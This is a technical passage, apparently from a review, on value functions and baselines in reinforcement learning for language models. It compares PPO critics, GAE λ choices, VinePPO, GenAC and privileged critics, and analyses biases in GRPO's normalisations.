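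The paper also offers a mathematical justification for separate settings, claiming that "plugging in an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias" to the policy gradient. The derivation starts from the form of GAE that averages estimates over different numbers of steps. It then drops the prediction $V(s_t)$ that each estimate subtracts, which is correct because $V(s_t)$ is a baseline.

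Every advantage estimate that stops before the end of the response adds the critic's prediction for the rest. That prediction depends on the token the policy chose, so its errors can bias the update. The claim that an "arbitrary" value function adds no bias is therefore true at λ = 1, where these later predictions disappear, but false at λ = 0.95. The failed PPO run is a counterexample, since its critic was copied from a reward model and the claim covers such critics. Training the critic with a different λ still adds no bias of its own, because the bias depends only on the critic's predictions and the λ used for the policy.

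### What VAPO added

Yue and colleagues provide a clearer test of the two remedies. They kept both and added five more changes to PPO, again with Qwen2.5 32B and a rule-based checker. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, and its peak stayed between 60 and 61 in three repeated runs. They then removed one change at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
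| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Removing any of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. These were a looser upper limit on PPO's clip, equal weight for every token in a batch, an extra loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers, and 16 responses per prompt. The critic's starting point mattered most. Without value pretraining, the model collapsed as it did under ordinary PPO.

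Length-adaptive λ is new in VAPO. It sets the policy's λ for a response of $l$ tokens to

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$. A 400-token response gets 0.95, and an 8,000-token response gets 0.9975. By the rule of thumb that GAE looks about $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps ahead, it now looks ahead by 5% of the response, whatever the length.

Yue and colleagues motivate the formula by pointing out that the final score fades, but the formula doesn't restore that score at the opening tokens. In a response of any substantial length, the score's weight there is about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two billionths. The critic therefore supplied nearly all the information about how an opening affects the outcome, and VAPO still did well. This supports the view that fading does little harm once the critic is good enough.

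*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with $\alpha = 1.5$, which leaves about half of the score's weight at the first token. It also trains the critic at λ = 1 on checkable answers, with models of up to 397 billion parameters. The initial policy produces few long, correct responses, so the critic learns little about them. *S3AC* instead pretrains the critic on responses pooled from weaker and stronger policies. Such narrow coverage might also explain why VC-PPO did worse after 150 steps of value pretraining than after 100.

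Venkatraman and colleagues start the critic as a copy of the policy with a random output layer and pretrain it for only 20 steps. Shen and colleagues also use a new output layer rather than the reward model's, with weights small enough to limit the size of the first predictions. Predictions close to zero everywhere carry little information, but they don't rise as the text nears its end, so they don't push the policy towards early answers as a copied reward model can.

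### Why λ = 1 did worse for the policy

In the VC-PPO experiments, the policy scored about 12 points lower at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.95, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found λ = 1 best in RLHF. Several differences between the settings could explain the conflicting results.

The mathematics responses could run to thousands of tokens, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue models wrote fewer than 40 on average. At λ = 1, the same final outcome enters the advantage of every token, including thousands that had little to do with it. Small amounts of randomness add up over a long response, which weakens Ahmadian and colleagues' argument that variance is low because the model has few likely choices at each token.

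The rewards were also coarser. The checker can give its highest and lowest scores, 1 and −1, to two solutions that differ only by a slip in the last line. A learned reward model gives graded scores and may score the two solutions closer together.

Pretraining probably also made the critic more accurate, which reduces the bias that a lower λ adds. The ByteDance researchers recommend a lower λ partly because it speeds up learning, so some of the gap may come from slower learning at λ = 1 and might have closed with more training.

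Length seems to be the most important difference, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Brown and colleagues found a λ of 0.95 close to optimal on short summaries and dialogues with learned reward models. The VC-PPO comparison also didn't test any values between 0.99 and 1. Shen and colleagues' formula gives a value in that range, about 0.99992 for an 8,000-token response, and the value that worked best for Venkatraman and colleagues on puzzles is in that range too. The results so far are therefore compatible with a best value very close to 1 for long responses.

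### The same fault with learned reward models

VC-PPO, VAPO and S3AC all used tasks with checkable answers. The value function also starts out poorly when a learned reward model supplies the reward, but there is much less evidence that this damages the policy in that setting.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models from seven base models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. At the end of the text, their scores were higher for the preferred response in 84% to 94% of pairs. Halfway through the responses, this was true in only 48% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

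The first half of a response contains more information than this. Nikulkov also trained reward models with two extra losses, which pull the score at each token towards the final score and towards the score at the next token. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and 89%, while accuracy at the end barely changed. The first loss is the same regression as value pretraining at λ = 1, except that it uses responses from the preference dataset instead of the policy's own.

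One such model can serve as both reward model and critic in PPO. This reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, but did not change the quality of the trained language model. This suggests that the usual critic's poor start does no lasting harm, since a better start would otherwise have been expected to produce a better policy.

Zheng and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Chinese dialogues. They compared starting the critic from the reward model, which they called a "less-than-perfect choice", with starting it from the instruction-tuned language model. The results were similar except early in training. They still recommend pretraining the critic, which made training more stable. Some of their PPO runs did collapse, but in those runs the responses became longer. They attribute the collapse to the policy finding patterns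 that the reward model overrates, which is an error in the reward.

Huang and colleagues' larger models trained well, even though the critic began with strongly negative predictions and λ was 0.95. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. In two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, however, the policy ran words together into long strings, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries less than 20% of the time. Those runs still earned a higher reward, which suggests an error in the reward. Huang and colleagues call this problem over-optimisation. The short responses probably limited any harm from the critic's poor start. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the real score kept about 7% of its weight even at the first token, and the critic had only a few dozen predictions to correct. None of these experiments tested long responses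 scored by a learned reward model, which would be a harder test.

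## How accurate trained value functions are

A critic's poor start does lasting harm only if training fails to correct it. Developers can check this with the continuation test from the frozen process example, in which the policy completes a prefix many times and the average reward is compared with the critic's prediction. The average is

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of continuations, $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th one, and "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, which means estimation by random sampling. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the true chance of success is $p$, the average typically has an error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. When $p = 0.5$, the error is about 0.17 with 9 continuations and 0.03 with 256.

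The critic's training loss can't replace this check. The critic trains on single outcomes, and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) distinguishes fitting those outcomes from matching the average outcome. If a prefix leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, an exact critic predicts 0.6 but still has a mean squared error of 0.24, because each outcome is either 1 or 0.

Researchers also report explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards or values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic no better than a constant guess, and it has no lower limit. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, reports an explained variance of −39 in trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, which means the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the returns it was predicting. Doubling the critic's learning rate,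 from 10 to 20 times the policy's, raised explained variance to 0.11.

### What VinePPO measured

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) checked PPO's critic against 256 continuations from each reasoning step. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics problems (MATH), with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tuned PPO's settings first and chose λ = 1.

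Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the 7-billion-parameter model's results on MATH in most detail. The critic often gave high values to states from which the policy almost always failed, and low values to states from which it usually succeeded. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference value started low and rose to 65% over training. The errors were also larger later in the response. They suspect that the critic memorises the early steps, which resemble its training data, and can't generalise to the more varied later ones.

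The critic did worst at comparing alternatives. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

Yet the critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues take as a sign of a well-trained critic. Both results can hold because most of the variation in value can come from differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the choice of next step typically changes its chance of success by 0.05. A critic whose estimates reflect only the difficulty of the problem would explain 98% of the variance but couldn't rank any two possible next steps in the same problem.

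*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* describes a tendency that would produce such a critic. In value flattening, as the paper calls it, the critic gives similar values to all the states in one response. With a single reward at the end and λ = 1, every prefix of a response has the same training target, so the critic can fit the data by recognising the response and predicting the same value at every state.

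### Replacing the critic with continuations

The VinePPO training method replaces the critic with sampled continuations. It splits each response into reasoning steps, samples nine continuations from the start of each step, and gives every token in a step the same advantage, which is the change in average reward across that step. In one example, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$. The policy's second step sets $x$ to 4 instead of finding the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ equal 4. That step receives an advantage of −0.6, and the later steps, which only carry the mistake through, receive 0.

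VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both sets of problems. It matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a ninth of the training steps with the smaller model and a little over a third with the larger one.

Part of this gain would remain even if PPO's critic were perfect, so it isn't a clean measure of the harm from an inaccurate critic. At λ = 1, the critic's errors can't bias the gradient, so VinePPO's benefit must come mainly from lower variance. When success and failure are equally likely, PPO's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5 even with an exact critic, because it contains the outcome of a single response. VinePPO's advantage is the difference between two averages of nine outcomes each, so its standard deviation is about 0.24.

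The price is a great deal of extra text. By a rough count, nine continuations from each step of a ten-step solution add up to about 50 times the length of the solution. Modern software generates them in parallel, so the measured slowdown was smaller:

| Model | PPO, seconds per training step | VinePPO, seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 80 | 380 |
| 7 billion parameters | 312 | 583 |

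Kazemnejad and colleagues report that VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one. The averages in the table support the figure for the larger model, but they imply about half the time for the smaller one. VinePPO also frees the 112 GB of memory that the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model needs.

These responses had at most 1,024 tokens. A response ten times longer, with steps of the same size, would need ten times as many continuations, each about ten times as long. That would take about a hundred times as much compute, which makes a good critic more attractive for long reasoning.

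### Letting the critic reason

An ordinary critic reads a prefix and makes its prediction in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this is too little computation. They trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would solve mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the error varied sharply between seeds.

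They also argue on theoretical grounds that a network of fixed depth can carry out only a limited number of computations one after another, and that some value functions probably require more. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it holds for mathematics solutions.

In generative actor-critic (GenAC), the critic writes out its reasoning about the partial solution and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to give the prediction $\hat v$. The critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward. The critic first learns to imitate assessments written by GPT-5. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, using the reward $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when $\hat v$ equals the true chance of success, so the critic can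 learn from single outcomes.

GPT-5 was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Its predictions were typically off by 0.36, and the trained critic's by 0.23. A critic has to predict whether a particular policy will succeed, and being good at mathematics isn't enough to do that. When its prompt left out the details about the policy, GPT-5's mean squared error rose to 0.164.

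Shan and colleagues repeated the ranking test with different numbers of candidate next segments. The table shows how often each critic picked the best one:

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

GenAC is more accurate than the ordinary critic. Its mean squared error was 20% lower on problems like those in training and 49% lower on graduate-level science questions. However, it still fails to identify the best of eight candidates two times in three.

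GenAC improved the policy modestly. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with GenAC, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from two small competition sets, and there was none on MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems. Runs with several seeds also favoured GenAC, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Each round of GenAC training took about 2.1 times as much computation as a round of standard PPO.

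### Giving the critic information the policy lacks

Another way to help the critic is to give it privileged information, meaning information that the policy never sees. Venkatraman and colleagues do this in *Le Critique*. For Reasoning Gym puzzles, the critic receives the correct answer, and for Sudoku, the completed grid. On CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's inputs or outputs, the critic receives three other responses to the same prompt and their rewards.

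The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model at λ = 1 and compared ordinary and privileged critics using equal compute. The privileged critic explained more of the variance in rewards and led to a higher final reward in all four comparisons. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic must work out much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, while a privileged critic can compare the grid with the solution. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than a group average and the privileged critic did better. Both critics needed two extra eight-GPU machines, so the comparison with group averages doesn't use equal hardware.

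Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, apply the idea to mathematics. They sample eight responses to each problem. When the critic evaluates one of them, its input also includes a correct and an incorrect response from the other seven. If all seven are wrong, the input includes two of them and the correct answer. Across five benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for ordinary PPO and 45.2% for GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter policy reached 51.6%, compared with 47.9% for PPO and 48.3% for GRPO.

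Liang and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to reduced uncertainty about the outcome, but this can't be right for a fixed policy. The problem determines the correct answer, and the policy samples the other responses independently, so neither changes the true chance that a given prefix will end well. An exact critic would gain nothing from seeing them. A real critic benefits because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself and because it can see what the current policy tends to do.

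A prediction that uses extra information is still a valid baseline as long as, given the text so far, that information is independent of the next token. A reference answer qualifies because it exists before the policy writes anything, and other responses to the prompt qualify because the policy samples them separately.

The response's later tokens, its final reward and any feedback on it do not meet the condition, because they depend on the token being evaluated. If the critic in the frozen process example received the final score as an input, it would predict 11 for every answer and 10 for every refusal. Every advantage would then be zero, so the policy would get no training signal, even though the critic's explained variance would be 1, the maximum.

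With a privileged critic, as with any other, the gradient is guaranteed to be unbiased only at λ = 1. Liang and colleagues state that their privileged critic adds no bias, but their proof covers only the prediction made before a token. When λ is below 1, the advantage estimate also uses later predictions. Privileged information may still reduce the resulting bias by making the critic more accurate.

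Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, a safeguard against a bad critic. Its baseline mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. TETHER uses the mixing weight that best predicted rewards in earlier batches, because fitting the weight to the current batch would let each response's reward affect its own baseline. Training starts with the average alone and adds the critic's prediction as the critic improves. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but on Sudoku it did worse than the average alone.

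### BiasGRPO and the claim about nuanced domains

All of these measurements use checkable answers. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) use a learned reward model to train language models to avoid social bias, such as stereotypes about race or religion. Citing an earlier paper, *Lean and Mean* (2025), they say critics are unreliable "in nuanced domains such as bias mitigation". They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with PPO and with GRPO, using the same small reward model for both.

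GRPO did better than PPO. On BOLD, a test of open-ended writing about social groups, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0293 before training to 0.0140 after GRPO and 0.0268 after PPO. On ambiguous questions designed to invite stereotypes, the GRPO model correctly answered that the information was insufficient 31.2% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the PPO model.

Reddy and colleagues inferred the critic's error, without measuring it, from PPO's weaker results, its uneven reward curve and two training statistics. The critic's loss fell only from 0.2507 to 0.2134, and the standard deviation of the reward averaged 0.1434 under PPO and 0.0668 under GRPO. That standard deviation depends on the prompts and the policy's responses as well as on the training method.

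PPO's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1279 at the end of training, or a variance of about 0.016. A critic that always guessed the average reward would have a mean squared error of about that size, but the reported loss is 13 times larger. The loss may be on a different scale or include other terms. If neither is true, the critic did worse than a constant guess. Nuance is a poor explanation for that, since a constant guess requires no understanding of bias. Too little training is more likely. Reddy and colleagues give a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for all their methods, while *T1* used a rate 15 times higher for its critic.

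GRPO also learned from four responses per prompt, while PPO's advantages relied on one. With two responses per prompt, GRPO's BOLD score was 0.0243, close to PPO's, and its accuracy on the ambiguous questions was 27.8%, below PPO's. An unreliable critic may still have contributed to PPO's weaker results, but this experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

### Half-finished refusals and hedged answers

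The accuracy figures from mathematics don't apply to a critic that predicts a reward model's scores. When the value is a probability of success, an error of 0.05 is five percentage points. Reward-model scores have no fixed scale, so the same error could be trivial or larger than the difference in score between an answer and a refusal.

A mathematics critic also has a different task, which is to judge whether the policy will reach the right answer from a partial solution. After "Sorry", nearly every continuation is a refusal, and the refusals probably receive similar scores, so the critic mainly has to learn how the reward model scores refusing this particular request. That may be easier than following a proof, but the critic still has to distinguish between requests, because "Sorry" deserves a high value after a dangerous request and a low one after a harmless question about a frozen process.

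The critic faces both problems when the policy hedges. Suppose a user asks when a minor treaty was signed, and the policy has written "I'm not certain, but I think it was". The value of this prefix depends on how often the policy goes on to give the right year, and on how the reward model scores a hedge before a right or a wrong year. A reference answer would help the critic estimate how often the policy gives the right year, but not how the reward model scores the hedge.

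Some of the faults found in mathematics could well recur here, because they come from how critics learn. Value flattening, for example, is possible because the critic receives one score per response whatever the subject. A flattened critic would give the text almost the same value before and after the word "Sorry". At a low λ, "Sorry" would then receive almost no credit or blame, even though it decided between answering and refusing.

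The continuation test would work here, and it would take little compute because refusals are short. If a developer sampled 100 continuations each from "Run" and "Sorry", and the scores after each opening had a standard deviation of 1, the measured gap between the two averages would typically be off by 0.14. That is precise enough to detect a difference of one point. None of these studies ran such a test on refusals or hedged answers, and it would not detect errors in the reward model's own scores.

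## Replacing the value function with an average over sampled responses

Instead of training a critic, developers can estimate the value of a prompt by sampling several responses and averaging their rewards, as RLOO and GRPO do. This estimates value only at the start of the response, not at later tokens. Subtracting the average from each reward changes the expected policy gradient by at most a constant factor. GRPO also divides by the length of the response and by the standard deviation of the rewards, and these divisions change what the policy learns.

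### Why subtracting the group mean is harmless

RLOO is unbiased because its baseline uses only the other responses, which the policy samples independently. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, which includes the response's own reward. This appears to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. But as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out, the result differs from RLOO's advantage only by a constant factor:

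$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)$$

In the group of one answer and three refusals to the frozen process question, RLOO gives the answer an advantage of +1 and each refusal −0.33. Subtracting the whole group's mean instead gives +0.75 and −0.25, which are the RLOO values multiplied by $\frac{G-1}{G}$, where $G$ is the group size. This factor is 0.75 for a group of four and 0.98 for a group of 64. It is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. For a reward of 1 or 0, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the expected update as $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of success on the prompt.

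The same update can be written as an average over pairs of responses. With $g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$,

$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)\,g_i=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the update shifts probability from the lower-scoring response to the higher-scoring one, in proportion to the gap between their scores. This suits learned reward models, because their training determines only these gaps. If one prompt's responses all score near 10 and another's all score near −2, subtracting each group's average removes this offset, which a critic would have to learn.

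An older baseline, the running average of all rewards during training, doesn't remove the offset. If the two prompts were equally common, that average would be about 4, and every response to the first prompt would get an advantage of about +6. Ahmadian and colleagues found RLOO's baseline much more effective.

### Variance and the choice of group size

A small group of responses gives a noisy estimate of the prompt's value. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, RLOO's advantage with $G$ responses has variance $\sigma^2\,G/(G-1)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ when the baseline is the prompt's exact value. This doubles the variance with two responses but raises it by only 14% with eight.

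Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the pairwise form to analyse the whole update. An average over all pairs in a sample is a U-statistic. Its error has a main part, which an ordinary average would also have, and a smaller part that shrinks faster as the sample grows. Zhou and colleagues conclude that with enough responses GRPO does as well as an "oracle" algorithm that uses the true value function. The group mean approaches the value of the prompt, so this oracle uses one value per prompt and gives no separate credit to individual tokens.

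They also find that the best group size depends on the training data and the model's architecture but not on the training budget. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a batch has $N$ responses in total and so covers $N/G$ prompts. The variance of the average update, after correcting for the constant factor, has the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(aG+b+\frac{c}{G-1}\Big)$$

Here $a$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, $b$ is the noise from sampling responses, and $c$ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. Larger groups improve the baseline but reduce the number of prompts. The variance is lowest at $G=1+\sqrt{c/a}$, which doesn't depend on $N$.

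Training can fail badly when groups are very small. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports training on grade-school mathematics with rewards of 1 or 0 and without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 28.4% with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight. In one logged run with groups of four, 69% of the groups had responses that were all right or all wrong, so every advantage in those groups was zero. Replacing the group mean with a fixed reference raised accuracy with groups of four to 73.8%. A fixed reference is also a valid baseline, so both methods update the model in the same direction on average, and the gap must come from noise and step size, not bias.

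### One advantage for every token

The drawback of removing the critic is that every token in a response gets the same credit. In the VinePPO example, GRPO would penalise the sound first step as much as the second step, which contained the mistake.

This adds variance but no bias. The same first step also appears in successful responses, and over many samples its credits and penalties average out to its true advantage. The variance grows with response length, which may help explain why VinePPO beat both methods on mathematics. On short dialogues and summaries scored by learned reward models, Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat PPO with every model and dataset they tried, and that treating the whole response as one action didn't hurt performance.

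### Dividing by response length

GRPO's loss averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Ignoring the clip, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Both answers are equally wrong, but the penalty on the longer one is ten times weaker. Among wrong answers, training therefore favours long ones. Among correct answers it favours short ones, because their tokens receive more credit. Length is a property of the response itself, so this is a bias that more samples can't remove.

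*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that dividing by each response's length may bias the model towards shorter outputs, whereas Liu and colleagues emphasise a bias towards longer ones. Both can be right, since the overall effect depends on how often long responses score above their group's mean. The survey lists two alternatives. One divides by the total length of all responses in the group, which gives every token the same weight. The other does not divide by length.

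Liu and colleagues remove both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation, and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a program checking the final answers. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO, the growth levelled off, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Because both divisions were removed together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from removing the length division alone.

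*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports changing the divisions one at a time while training a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The gain is about as large as the difference between the two runs. Removing only the length division didn't beat standard GRPO in both runs. Eighty steps may be too few for a length bias to build up, and accuracy alone wouldn't reveal one.

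Long wrong answers don't prove the bias either. Liu and colleagues measured responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first teaching it to follow instructions. Its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 1,039 and 621, so wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long both before and after. Liu and colleagues suspect that hard questions need longer responses and lead to more errors.

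Liu and colleagues also found length division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. They suggest that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same fixed length. In a comparison between PPO and GRPO, both methods may therefore have the length bias.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

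With a reward of 1 or 0, the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it multiplies the prompt's expected update by

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight $w(p) = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Training no longer maximises the average success rate. Zhou and colleagues credit Davis and Recht with proving that it instead maximises an arcsine function of the success rate. This follows because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $w(p)$.

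Even with the factor of 4.6, hard prompts don't dominate training. If a single number sets the odds of success, as in the frozen process example, the gradient of $p$ with respect to that number is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0475 at $p=0.05$. Without division by the standard deviation, the even prompt therefore has about five times the influence of the hard one. With the division, the values are 0.5 and 0.22, so the even prompt still has more than twice the influence.

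The formula also assumes a large group. With eight responses, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time produces no correct answer in 66% of groups, and those groups contribute nothing. The weight averaged over all groups is about 2.5 at $p=0.05$ and 1.9 at $p=0.5$, a much smaller difference than the formula gives.

Individual responses can still receive very large advantages. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the example of a group of 16 responses in which the only correct one receives an advantage of 3.87. If eight were correct, each of those eight would receive 1. On a multiple-choice question, the lone correct answer may be a lucky guess, and training then strongly reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

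For a 0/1 reward, the division can't reverse the expected update on a single prompt. On average, $g_i$ equals $\nabla p/p$ for a correct response and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ for a wrong one. So any rule that credits correct responses and penalises wrong ones, by amounts that depend only on how many in the group were correct, pushes the policy towards a higher $p$ on that prompt. The division changes how much each prompt counts when different prompts' updates to the network's shared weights conflict.

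A learned reward model's graded scores don't have this guarantee. Scores of 10, 10, 10 and 11 give the best response an advantage of 1.73, and so do scores of 10, 10, 10 and 20. Training this way could favor a frequent small gain over a rarer but much larger one, even if the larger gain is worth more on average. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise in the scores when the responses are nearly equal.

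### The dispute over biased group averages

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that subtracting the group mean is biased even without any division. They consider only mixed groups, which contain at least one correct and one wrong response, because other groups give no update. They prove that within mixed groups the method underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones.

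If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p=0.1$ and we sample groups of eight responses, all eight are wrong in 43% of groups. In the other groups, the mean reward averages about 0.18. Subtracting that average from a correct answer's reward of 1 gives an estimated advantage of 0.82, below the true advantage of 0.9. Averaging over correct answers instead of over groups lowers the estimate to 0.79, because groups with more correct answers count more and have higher means.

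The table averages over responses and adds the wrong answers and the uniform groups.

| Response | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

The last column in both rows is the true advantage multiplied by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, which is seven eighths here. The penalty of 0.17 in mixed groups is too large, but wrong answers in uniform groups receive no penalty, and the two errors cancel. The expected update over all groups is therefore unbiased up to scale.

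An earlier version of the paper called the estimate "inherently biased" and argued that leaving out uniform groups doesn't affect training because they produce no gradient. But the zeros from those groups still count toward the average. The current version makes the narrower, correct claim that the estimate is biased conditional on the group being mixed.

Yang and colleagues also propose a correction that increases the credit for correct answers and reduces the penalty for wrong ones on prompts that are harder than the policy's recent average. It does the reverse on easier prompts. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correction raised GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the hardest problems in MATH500 and changed little on the easier ones.

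They take this pattern as indirect evidence of the bias. But with a 0/1 reward, the correction gives hard prompts more weight and leaves the direction of the expected update on each prompt unchanged. The extra weight alone could explain better results on hard problems, even if GRPO's estimate were unbiased.

### When discarding uniform groups matters

Some programs don't leave uniform groups in the batch. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples more prompts than it needs and discards those whose responses are all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that the discarded share grows during training, as the policy learns to solve more prompts every time. Whether this changes the objective depends on what replaces the discarded groups:

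- If the program discards them and still divides by the original number of groups, nothing changes, since they contributed zero anyway.
- If it fills the gaps with fresh prompts drawn at random from the same set, the expected update grows by the same factor for every prompt. The steps are larger, but the balance between prompts stays the same.
- If it samples the same prompt again until the group is mixed, each prompt's update grows by a different factor, one divided by the chance of a mixed group. With eight responses and no division by the standard deviation, that factor is 1.01 at $p=0.5$, 1.8 at $p=0.1$ and 13 at $p=0.01$.

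Resampling the same prompt therefore shifts training towards very hard and very easy prompts. Capping the number of attempts, as in the baseline described in *Where Groups Split* (2026), would also limit this shift.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects to discarding uniform groups for a different reason. As $p$ falls towards zero, discarding them greatly increases the average penalty on a wrong answer but barely changes the credit for a correct one. The paper concludes that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled instead of strengthening the correct ones.

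The arithmetic matches the table, where the average penalty per response nearly doubles and the average credit stays at 0.79. But correct answers make up 18% of responses in mixed groups, up from 10% overall. Credits and penalties sum to zero in every group, so total credit grows by the same amount as total penalty. The averages are therefore not evidence that discarding the other groups tilts the expected update towards avoiding mistakes.

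### Positive advantages for poor responses

With graded rewards, a bad response can receive a positive advantage because the others in its group were worse. Suppose negative scores mean failure and a group scores −3, −3, −3 and −1. The mean is −2.5, so the last response has an advantage of +1.5, and training makes it more likely. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that training should never reinforce a failed response. Their method replaces the group mean with a fixed threshold whenever the mean falls below it:

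$$b=\max\big(R_{\text{min}},\ \bar R\big)$$

With a threshold of 0, the four advantages in the example are −3, −3, −3 and −1.

An exact critic would also give a positive advantage to the best of several failures, so the +1.5 isn't an estimation error. Reinforcing that response is desirable if a score of −1 really is better than −3, because it raises the expected reward. Garg and colleagues are concerned with cases where the fault lies in the reward because it doesn't reliably rank failures, as can happen with scores from a judge model.

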